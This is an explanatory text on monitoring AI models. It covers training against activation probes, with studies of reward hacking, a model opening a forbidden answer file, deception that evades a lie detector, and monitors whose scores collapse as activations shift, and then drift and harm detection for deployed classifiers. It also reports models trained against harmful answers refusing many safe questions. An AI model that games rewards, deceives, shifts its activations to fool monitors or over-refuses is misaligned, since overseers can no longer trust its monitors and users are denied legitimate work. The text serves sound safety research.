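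Detaching the score doesn't freeze the activations, which still shift whenever the weights change. Developers can avoid this by running the text through a separate copy of the model with fixed weights and computing the score there, so that the same text always gets the same score. Either way, training still rewards any output that the monitor wrongly scores as harmless.

### Training a classifier to ignore a known cue

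An attached score can make a classifier more robust when the developers know which misleading cue the classifier uses. Fel and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the classifier could predict every training label from the background alone.

The missing information came from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds and without class labels. The average difference between the activations for the two backgrounds gave a direction v that represents "background". The simplest penalty measures how strongly the classifier's output depends on that direction:

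ω = E[⟨∇s(z), v⟩²]

Here z is the vector of activations and s(z) is the classifier's score for "waterbird". Suppose s = 2 × beak shape + 3 × background. Moving one unit along the background direction changes s by 3, so the penalty is 9. Training can remove the penalty by reducing the 3 to zero, and the classifier can still use beak shape.

Fel and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. When they trained the whole network, it was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the different versions of the penalty, averaged over three runs. The gain is much larger than those from CORAL and similar penalties, but those penalties were used without anyone naming the misleading cue.

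The second test used chest X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with the disease had a drain and no other patient did. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. The penalties closed most of this gap. Some versions exceeded 56.0% when a language model picked out the suspicious features without labels showing which patients had drains.

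The X-ray result is weaker than the one for birds. An accuracy of 56% is poor for a yes-or-no question, and each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes that group's accuracy by four points. Fel and colleagues also computed the directions from 600 X-rays balanced by disease and drain, which a team could instead add to the training data.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues define five levels at which a monitor can still work after training has changed the activations. Each successive level allows more of the original monitor to change.

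| Level | What the team tests | What success at this level shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The existing monitor still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | A linear probe can still read the concept, perhaps along a new direction |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe on the same layer | The layer still contains the concept, perhaps in a form that linear probes miss |
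| 4 | A new probe on a different layer | The concept is readable somewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the inputs or outputs | The concept is detectable from outside, whatever the activations contain |

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe can also use combinations of activations. On Waterbirds, the researchers applied LEACE, an existing method for removing a concept from a network's activations, to an intermediate layer. The original probe's AUROC for detecting the background fell to 0.44, and a new linear probe reached only 0.59. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers, so anyone who stopped testing at level 2 would have wrongly concluded that the background information was gone.

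The form of the penalty also affects what a monitor can still read from the activations. With the simple penalty above, applied to the last layer, the original probe kept an AUROC near 1. The most accurate penalties brought its AUROC close to chance, and a new nonlinear probe failed too. Some versions multiply the classifier's dependence on the background by the amount of background in the activations. In the two-feature example, such a penalty is (3 × background)², which training can reduce to zero either by making the classifier ignore the feature or by removing the feature from the activations. Removing it does no harm if nobody needs to detect backgrounds, but would be a problem for a concept that is supposed to trigger an alarm.

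The direction that represents a concept in the model can also change during training. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the background direction every 100 steps in their main experiments. In a separate test on sycophancy, where a language model gives up its answer because the user objects, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe still had a perfect AUROC.

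### The forbidden file

In a test of behaviour, Fel and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file held the exact answer, but the model had instructions not to open it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost stopped the model from opening the file, also within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96–98%. This worked with attached scores, detached scores and scores from a separate model with fixed weights, with results averaged over three runs for each. A score based on a random direction had no effect. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

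The number puzzle was a favourable test because the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without opening the file. Real tasks rarely have such an easy alternative. But the good behaviour carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of attempts at the chess puzzles. This rose to 99% after ordinary training on the number puzzle, and fell to at most 0.4% after training with any of the probe scores.

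The three methods differed much more in their effect on the monitor. The researchers fed saved outputs from the original model through each trained model and measured the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions. Chance is 0.5. With attached scores, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. With the other two methods, it stayed at 0.87–0.90. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

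Detaching the score therefore partly protected the original probe without making behaviour worse. The fall from 0.98 to 0.88 still means that the average error rate rose from 2% to 12%.

### Harmful answers and extra refusals

In the next experiment, Fel and colleagues used the monitor's score as the whole reward to train two language models to give fewer harmful answers. The models were Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B altered to stop it refusing requests. They compared an attached probe, a method from earlier work, with a detached score computed on a frozen copy of the original model. A separate language model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

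| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe questions not answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 9% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached probe | 0.16 | 9% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 33% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 11% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached probe | 0.19 | 14% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen copy | 0.01 | 19% | 0.85 |

The frozen-copy method reduced harmfulness further and kept the original probe nearly intact, but the models refused more safe questions. The refusal column uses questions that played no part in choosing the checkpoints. On the questions used to choose them, the refusal rate was 14–20% with the frozen copy and 2–10% with the attached probe. The unseen questions are a fairer guide because the selection rule capped refusals at 20% on the others. With the frozen copy, Mistral refused one in three of the unseen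 safe questions, which is a serious drawback for its users. Still, the attached probe never brought harmfulness below 0.15 at any penalty strength that met the same limits on refusals and general ability.

These two methods differed in both probe and route, so the table alone doesn't show that attaching the score caused the damage. A further experiment provides stronger evidence that it did. When the researchers added an attached probe penalty to a method that scored outputs on the frozen copy, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

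Longer training with the attached score made the original probe less accurate. After 400 updates on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87. With the frozen copy, the harm scores remained low during longer training, but the answers eventually stopped being useful. The monitoring results over time come from one run per setting, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but their direction agrees with the three-run averages for the forbidden file.

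### A penalty on the reward or on the loss

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found an even larger difference between the two routes. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming problems with a flawed grader that sometimes rewarded incorrect programs. The original model almost never exploited the flaws, but it learned to do so during ordinary reinforcement learning.

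They prepared their monitors before this training began. Another language model wrote examples of honest and dishonest solutions, and they recorded the original model's activations as it processed these examples. Their main monitor, RET, condenses the history of activations into a few numbers and computes a hacking score from one of those numbers. They also tested a linear probe and a simple difference of averages.

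One set of runs lowered the reward of text the monitor flagged, with no gradient through the monitor. The other set left the rewards unchanged and added the monitor's score to the loss, with gradients flowing through the monitor into the model. The second method uses only the second term of the gradient. Training lasted 720 steps, twice the original length, and each setting had three runs.

With the reward penalty, both RET and the linear probe held hacking near zero in all three runs, and the models solved more new problems honestly than they did after unguided training. The loss penalty suppressed hacking at first but usually failed later. Three of the four monitors failed in every run, and the fourth, a variant of RET, held hacking near zero in two of three runs.

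To test the monitors, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed 553 labelled responses, 278 of them hacks, through the trained models. After training with the reward penalty, the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacks, with few false alarms. After training with the loss penalty, the monitors flagged no responses in any of the 12 runs. The model behaved well in only two of those runs, so the lack of alarms could not be used to tell whether it was behaving well.

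Yet in the runs with the standard version of RET, its AUROC for individual tokens was still 0.992–0.993. It ranked hacking tokens above honest ones almost perfectly, but the scores had fallen too far for the old threshold to work. A new threshold might have restored the alarms, although the researchers did not test whether resetting it during training would have prevented the hacking. Balanced accuracy also depends on a threshold, so part of its fall from 0.98 to 0.57 in the forbidden-file test may have the same cause. An outdated threshold can't explain the harmfulness results, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell there.

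The 553 responses came from an earlier model, so the test shows whether the monitors detect known hacks, but not whether they would detect those the newly trained models might write. The researchers had also looked at outputs from the earlier hacking model when they chose one of RET's thresholds, so the preparation was not entirely blind.

### When training with a lie detector produced honesty

A monitor can influence training even more indirectly, by affecting which examples the model learns from. Cundy and Gleave studied this with a probe that detects lies. They trained models on pairs of responses, one truthful and one deceptive, labelled with the preferred response. If the probe flagged a response, a careful and expensive labeller reviewed it. Otherwise, a cheap labeller judged it and tended to prefer the lie.

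The experiment simulated the labellers with fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The probability of preferring a lie with score R to the truth is e^R/(e^R + e), which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. Lying without being detected was therefore still the best strategy, and the question was whether the models would learn it. Three conditions made a large difference:

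- **The detector's sensitivity.** When the model learned from its own outputs and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's responses were deceptive. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% were.
- **The training method.** Models that learned directly from the fixed pairs, without generating outputs of their own, were deceptive less than 25% of the time at realistic sensitivities.
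- **The distance from the starting model.** Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of responses were undetected lies when this penalty was weak, and the deception rate approached zero when it was strong.

The third condition depends on having an honest model to stay close to. The starting models here had already received training in honesty.

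Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. They attribute part of this drop to the larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning started. The 14% figure is still high, and it comes from a single run.

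The follow-up also showed that the detector's rate of false alarms depends heavily on its training data. When the data matched the task, a detector that caught 90% of lies flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses in all but the smallest models. For the Qwen models, a detector trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. To check whether the monitor had become stale, the researchers retrained the probe on the trained model's activations. This changed the measured rates of undetected deception by no more than the usual variation between runs.

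### Detached scores that failed

Detached scores have also failed. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole, using ten runs per setting. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when either a probe or a language-model judge flagged an output, and let no gradient through the monitor. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, an effect Fel and colleagues had seen mainly with attached scores.

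Several differences might explain the conflict. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on data from other tasks, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained theirs on examples of the exploits they expected. When Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on their own task, it suppressed hacking much better, although the activations still shifted in runs it was not trained on. Their problems were also harder to solve honestly, since the model could solve only about 20% of them at the start. With easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

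A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of whether it would work. The researchers built artificial monitors by flipping correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones with the same or higher accuracy.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but were associated with larger shifts in the activations. Dropping flagged outputs from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift when the monitor was a probe, but hacking still occurred in some runs. The best combinations of changes, which included lower thresholds, easier problems and more capable judges, also helped in two other settings. In medical advice, they reduced undue agreement with patients to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biography writing, the improved judge cut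 hallucination by 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. Wong and colleagues report that no method eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

A low monitor score at the end of training doesn't show whether the model hacks rarely or often. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a model in six runs with two closely related monitors, using detached scores. The median score at the end was exactly zero in all six runs, but 9–16% of outputs were hacks in three of them and 88–94% in the other three. Some runs with very different hack rates had the same settings except for the random seed.

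Zhou and Tao also found a simpler failure. Their probe had passed a test on saved outputs, with an AUROC of 0.775, but the training code read its score at a different position in the text. The score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, so it had almost no effect on training, and at least 95% of outputs were hacks in all three runs. A team should check that the score separates good outputs from bad ones at the position where training reads it.

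### Checking the model and the monitor afterwards

The evidence favours detached scores over attached ones when the team wants to keep using the same monitor, but neither ensures that the monitor's score is trustworthy after training. A team that has trained on a monitor's score can check the result in four steps.

1. **Keep one monitor out of training.** Its score must not affect the reward, the loss, the labels or the choice of checkpoint. Cundy and Gleave recommend this too, but keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from Aether Research, describes tests in which training on a probe's score made language-model monitors worse at separating hacks from honest code, and training on a weak language-model monitor did the same to probes. In one run, a strong held-out monitor's AUROC fell from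 0.996 to 0.810. These are early results from one model and one task, but Wong and colleagues saw something similar. When the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, that of three other judges fell by 30–34%. The held-out monitor should therefore differ from the training monitor as much as possible, and the team should test it on labelled cases as well. The Aether post suggests using it a few times during training, because the decline tends to be gradual. If the team keeps adjusting the training to improve the held-out score, however, that monitor is no longer held out.

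2. **Measure behaviour separately.** File-access logs can show whether a model opened a forbidden file, and hidden tests can show whether its code works. Where no such record exists, people can label a random sample of outputs. The sample should include outputs that no monitor flagged, since those are where missed errors would be. If 300 random outputs contain no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%. The team should also measure refusals and ordinary task performance, which would have revealed Mistral's unanswered questions.

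3. **Retest the old monitor.** Before training starts, the team should save labelled examples of good and bad outputs, because bad ones may be hard to find later. Afterwards, it runs them through the trained model and records the missed-error rate and false alarm rate at the original threshold, along with the AUROC. It should add newly labelled outputs from the trained model if there are enough. If the AUROC is still high but the alarms have stopped, a new threshold may be all the monitor needs.

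4. **Refit the monitor if its AUROC has fallen.** The team can start with a linear probe on the same layer and then try nonlinear probes and other layers, testing each on examples that it did not use for fitting. If a new probe works, it can replace the old one, with its own threshold and error rates. If none works, the concept may have gone from the activations or the probes may be too weak to find it. The team then has to rely on direct measurements of behaviour and on monitors that read the model's inputs and outputs.

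## Detecting drift and harm in a deployed model

A classifier and its monitor can both work on release day and get worse later, as lenses wear, seasons change and cities put up new signs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose separate statistical tests for changed data and for performance that has dropped by more than a set tolerance. Performance is what the team cares about, but testing it usually requires labels. Tests for changed inputs need none, but they also raise alarms about harmless changes.

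### Three measures of changed data

Suppose the team records the brightness of every photograph. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares the training photographs with the new ones on this single feature. Write F(x) for the share of photographs darker than x. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_new(x)|

If half of the training photographs are darker than some level and 70% of this week's are, the KS statistic D is at least 0.20. The KS test raises an alarm when a D this large would be rare if nothing had changed. With a large training set and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold for D is about 1.36/√n for n new photographs. The threshold is 0.19 for 50 photographs, 0.10 for 200 and 0.014 for 10,000, so at high volumes the test reacts to changes far too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues suggest the related Anderson–Darling test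 when changes in rare, extreme values are important.

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts the feature into bins, often ten, and adds up

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of training cases in bin i and aᵢ is the share of new ones. With only two bins, divided at the brightness level above, PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17. The usual industry threshold is 0.2, whatever the number of cases. This causes trouble with small batches, because random variation alone gives an average PSI of about (number of bins − 1)/n. With ten bins and 50 photographs, the average is 0.18 when nothing has changed. With 200 photographs, it is 0.045.

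Both measures can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose red signs used to appear mostly against bright backgrounds and blue signs mostly against dark ones, and then the pairing reverses. Redness and brightness each keep the same distribution, so neither KS nor PSI changes. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which also serves as a training penalty, can detect the reversal because it compares all the features at once. To set a threshold, the team pools the old and new cases, splits the pool at random a hundred times or more, and computes MMD for each split. The team raises an alarm if the MMD between the actual old and new cases is larger than 95% of the values from the random splits.

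MMD is slow on large datasets because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases. Computing it for 100 random splits of 5,000 old and 5,000 new cases takes about 2.5 billion comparisons between the two sets. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) avoids the random splits by working in small batches. The method measures the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of older held-out data and to a batch of new data, then uses a t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. With 50 batches of 100 cases, this takes about a million comparisons.

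### SafeML

SafeML turns these distances into a procedure for classifiers. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Before release, store the distribution of each feature for each class in the trusted training data.
2. In service, collect new cases in a buffer and group them by predicted class.
3. When there are enough cases, compute the distance between each group and the stored distribution for that class.
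4. If the distance is small, keep trusting the classifier. If it is slightly above the threshold, collect more cases. If it is far above, switch to another system or call a person.

Grouping inputs by predicted class can help reveal errors. If the classifier labels the new electric-scooter signs "stop", they enter the "stop" group and shift its features away from those of real stop signs.

Aslansefat and colleagues also tried to estimate accuracy from the distances, with mixed results. One test used XOR, an artificial dataset in which the class depends on a combination of two features. For a linear classifier, the KS distance implied an accuracy of 0.77, but the true accuracy averaged 0.59 and was only 0.51 in the worst of ten rounds. For four other classifiers, the estimate was about 0.93, although their accuracy never fell below 0.97. A likely reason is that each XOR feature, taken alone,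 has much the same distribution in both classes, so distances on single features contain little information about errors. The distance is hard to trust as a measure of accuracy because it can overestimate a bad classifier, which is the dangerous kind of mistake.

The original procedure did not specify how many cases to buffer or where to set the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues propose a method for each. They set the buffer size using power analysis, which calculates how many cases a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For example, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a feature's average with 80% probability, at a 5% false alarm rate, requires about 63 cases in each group. Detecting a shift half as large requires about 250.

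They tried this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a classifier that labelled a car's driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. Power analysis gave a maximum of 91 cases, which they raised to 120, or four seconds of simulation at 30 frames a second. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 120 of them contain less information than 120 independent cases.

To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues start from the distance between misclassified test cases and the training data. They raise the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and count true and false alarms at each step. With the moderate driver, this gave a workable threshold for most of the distance measures, though not for KS. With the dangerous driver, the trade-off between true and false alarms was much worse. The test was also easy because it compared batches in which the classifier got every case wrong with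 batches in which it got at least 80% right, and a real decline usually falls between the two.

On a set of German traffic signs, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But the classifier was so accurate that the researchers had left one kind of sign out of its training to create more errors, and most of the errors came from that sign. The result shows that the distance can detect an unknown class, but it is weaker evidence that the distance can detect errors on familiar signs. According to SafeML's documentation, experts on each application must still choose the buffer size and threshold.

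### False alarms from repeated testing

Running a KS test on many features produces frequent false alarms, even when each test has a false alarm rate of only 5%. With 14 independent features and no drift, the chance of at least one alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%, so a team can expect alarms on about 15 days in a 30-day month. SafeML runs even more tests. With 43 signs and ten features, it makes 430 comparisons each time, and a 5% rate would give about 21 false alarms. Real features are usually correlated, which changes these figures but doesn't remove the problem.

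The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 14 features gets a threshold of 0.05/14 = 0.0036. The daily chance of a false alarm falls back to about 5%. Over 30 days, that still gives 1.5 false alarms on average and a 78% chance of at least one, because the correction accounts for testing 14 features but not for repeating the tests every day.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms on the Adult Income dataset, which has 14 features. Each simulated month had 30 daily batches drawn from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

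| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The PSI results fit the arithmetic above. At 50 cases a day, random variation alone brings a single feature's index close to 0.2 on average, and there are 14 features. A team with small batches should calculate its own PSI threshold by drawing batches of the same size from old data.

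The KS results are harder to interpret. Singh says in the summary that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in the detailed results the KS counts are the same with and without it at every batch size. The MMD counts are also the same, but MMD gives one result for all the features together and so needs no correction for their number. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007 instead of 0.0036.

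The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. Over all ten batch sizes, KS raised 11 false alarms in 1,500 days, a rate of 0.7%. A single test at a threshold of 0.05 would raise about 75, and 14 independent tests would raise about 770. The observed rate is close to that of one test at 0.007, so both versions may have used the stricter threshold by mistake. Singh doesn't explain how the 14 KS results combine into a daily alarm, which could also affect the rate. The paper is good evidence about PSI and small batches, but not about the correction's effect.

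Singh also added real drift by gradually raising people's ages over ten days. With a five-year shift, KS raised an alarm on 30% of the drift days and PSI on 40%. With a 20-year shift, these rose to 90% and 84%, and the first alarm came after two to three days on average. MMD never detected the change, even at 20 years. Singh attributes this to MMD's default settings, but a distance computed over all 14 features can also easily miss a change in one.

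### Testing for harm

None of these alarms shows that the classifier has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for that directly, using labels that arrive after the predictions. Their hypotheses are

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε (no harmful shift)

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε (harmful shift)

where R_S is the model's risk, or expected loss, in the original conditions, R_T is its risk in service and ε is the tolerance. For the traffic signs, the loss can be 1 for a misread sign and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the error rate. With an original error rate of 5% and a tolerance of five percentage points, a shift is harmful only if it raises the error rate above 10%.

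The team knows neither rate exactly, so it uses confidence bounds:

1. Compute an upper bound on the original error rate. With 500 errors in 10,000 test photographs, a standard bound that holds with 97.5% confidence is 6.4%.
2. After each newly labelled photograph, compute a lower bound on the error rate in service.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound is above 6.4% + 5% = 11.4%.

An ordinary confidence bound isn't suitable for step 2. Its 2.5% chance of being wrong applies to a single check, scheduled in advance, and checking every day gives it many chances to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated repeated checks with a bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time. The false alarm rate soon passed 10% as data accumulated.

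Splitting the allowed false alarm rate among the checks would restore the guarantee but make the test weak. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two such schemes, and even the more generous one gives the 30th check only 0.07% of the total allowed rate.

The team instead uses a time-uniform lower bound, which stays below the true rate at all times with a probability of 97.5%. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that each new photograph will be misread, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 11.4%. If the true rate is 11.4% or less, no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem about such games then caps the chance of ever reaching 40 coins at one in 40, or 2.5%. The lower bound passes 11.4% when the gambler reaches 40 coins. The 2.5% cap covers the whole run of bets, so the team can check after every photograph without making a false alarm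 more likely. Adding the 2.5% for the bound in step 1 brings the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

The gambling example also gives a rough idea of the delay. If the error rate had been 20% since monitoring began, even a gambler who knew this would need about 120 labelled photographs to reach 40 coins. At 15%, the gambler would need about 600.

When the error rate may drift, the test uses a different bound and applies to the average rate since monitoring began, so a long period of few errors can delay the alarm. If the rate jumps to 20% after 10,000 labelled photographs at 5%, the average takes another 5,000 photographs to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every time step and any test can raise the alarm. The guarantee then becomes an average time to a false alarm of at least 1/δ steps, where δ is each test's false alarm probability.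 With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 steps, so the team would need a much smaller value, such as 0.0001.

In one experiment, a network was trained on clean handwritten digits and then given altered ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Some alterations were harmless. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though people would hardly find it confusing. In another experiment, prediction sets were tested on images with three levels of fog. The sets were designed to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful, but a test for changes in the data could have raised alarms at all three levels.

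The method makes no assumption about the form of the shift, but it needs a bounded loss, independent cases and labelled cases that represent the inputs the model receives in service. If drivers report signs only when the car gets them wrong, the measured error rate will be far too high. The team should therefore pick photographs for labelling at random.

### Using a second model to save labels

Unlabelled photographs keep arriving for free, but labelling them takes time and money. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label the unlabelled cases and a few true labels to correct its mistakes.

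Suppose a large network that is too slow for the car labels the photographs afterwards. Let S be the share of photographs on which the car's classifier disagrees with the large network, and let T be the true error rate among the labelled ones. The estimate is

R = η S_unlabelled + (T_labelled − η S_labelled)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the large network. With η = 1, suppose S is 8% on 1,500 unlabelled photographs. On 100 labelled ones, S is 9% and T is 11%. The large network therefore understates the error rate by two points on the labelled photographs, and the estimate is 8% + 2% = 10%.

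The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. If the second model is good, T and S rise and fall together in the labelled sample, so their difference varies less than T alone, which tightens the lower bound and triggers the alarm earlier. The method chooses η from past data only, which preserves the guarantee on false alarms.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The first test added increasing noise to images. The true risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, or about 800 when the monitor used only labelled cases. A monitor without any labels never raised an alarm. In the second test, a small language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer. Its risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

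The second model therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in one test and an eighth in the other, which reduced the number of labels needed by 30 to 40. Better labelling models shortened it more. With GPT-4.1, the alarm on the question-answering task came at about step 450, compared with 509 for the weakest model tried. These tests used a lenient total false alarm probability of 25%, so a team that wants 5% should expect longer delays. The measured false alarm rate on the question-answering task stayed below its target throughout.

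### Predicting errors without labels

In credit scoring and medicine, the true label can take months to arrive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the output of an error predictor, a second model trained on labelled cases to estimate the first model's loss from the input. Averaging these estimates works badly if the predictor is inaccurate, so the paper uses them only to separate probable errors from other cases. The predictor then has to rank cases reasonably well, but it doesn't have to estimate the size of each error accurately. The paper sets the cut-off on separate labelled data so that at most 20% of the flagged cases are false alarms.

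In service, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases with a time-uniform bound and subtracts the share that are false alarms. The confidence monitor from the first traffic-sign example illustrates the arithmetic, although too many of its alarms are false to meet the 20% limit. It flagged 8.75% of the test photographs, with errors accounting for 4% of all photographs and correct predictions for 4.75%. If the flagged share rises to 15% in November and false alarms still make up at most 4.75% of all photographs, the model is wrong on at least 10.25% of them.

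The guarantee holds only if correct but flagged cases do not become more common. Fog could easily violate this condition by making the classifier less confident about signs it still classifies correctly. If the same 15% of photographs are flagged but false alarms have risen to 11% of photographs, only the remaining 4% are errors, and no harm has occurred. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their tests, but a team can't check the condition in service without labels.

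They tried more than 7,000 artificial shifts on four tabular datasets. On average, the cut-off method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results aren't fully comparable, because a shift counted as harmful for each method if that method raised an alarm when given the true errors. There were 2,971 harmful shifts for the cut-off method and 1,218 for the averaging method.

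A more realistic test used US census data. Models trained to predict income in one state in 2014 then received data from other states and from years up to 2018. The cut-off method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while averaging the predicted errors detected 1%. About 2% of the cut-off method's alarms were false. The shift began at case 3,300, and the method detected it at case 3,727 on average. The test counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so the shifts it missed could include very minor ones.

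### Disagreement between models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement as the warning sign. Models that fit the training data about equally well give similar answers on familiar inputs, but may diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the training data do not settle the answer. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. Train the classifier with a last layer that represents a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
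2. Draw a group of familiar held-out cases, sample many versions of the predictions from that range, and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the classifier's main answers. Repeat this for many groups.
3. In service, compute the same figure for a group of new cases. Raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the stored figures.

If the highest disagreement rate is below 16% in nine out of ten familiar groups, a rate of 24% among 50 new photographs triggers an alarm. The device in the car needs neither labels nor the training data. But the special last layer has to be part of training, so a team can't simply add D3M to a finished classifier.

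Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often D3M and its closest competitor, Detectron, raised an alarm, with the false alarm rate set at 10%.

| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease data from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
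| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Detectron and D3M each did better in three of the six comparisons, but Detectron needs the training data and has to retrain models while the system is in service. D3M's results varied a lot. On the heart disease data with 50 cases, the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points, so a team could easily end up with a monitor much weaker than average.

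Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records. They first trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. The data drifted over the following years with little effect on the model's performance, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Performance clearly dropped, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

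The theory behind D3M covers an idealised version of the method with two classes. It connects disagreement with error by assuming that the correct label for any given input stays the same and that the inputs don't change too much.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose a country switches its speed limits from miles to kilometres per hour on 1 March and leaves the signs as they are. A sign reading "30" now means 30 kilometres per hour instead of 30 miles per hour, so the classifier gets every speed limit wrong. If a fifth of the photographs show speed limits, its overall error rate jumps from 5% to about 24%, even though the photographs look the same as they did in February.

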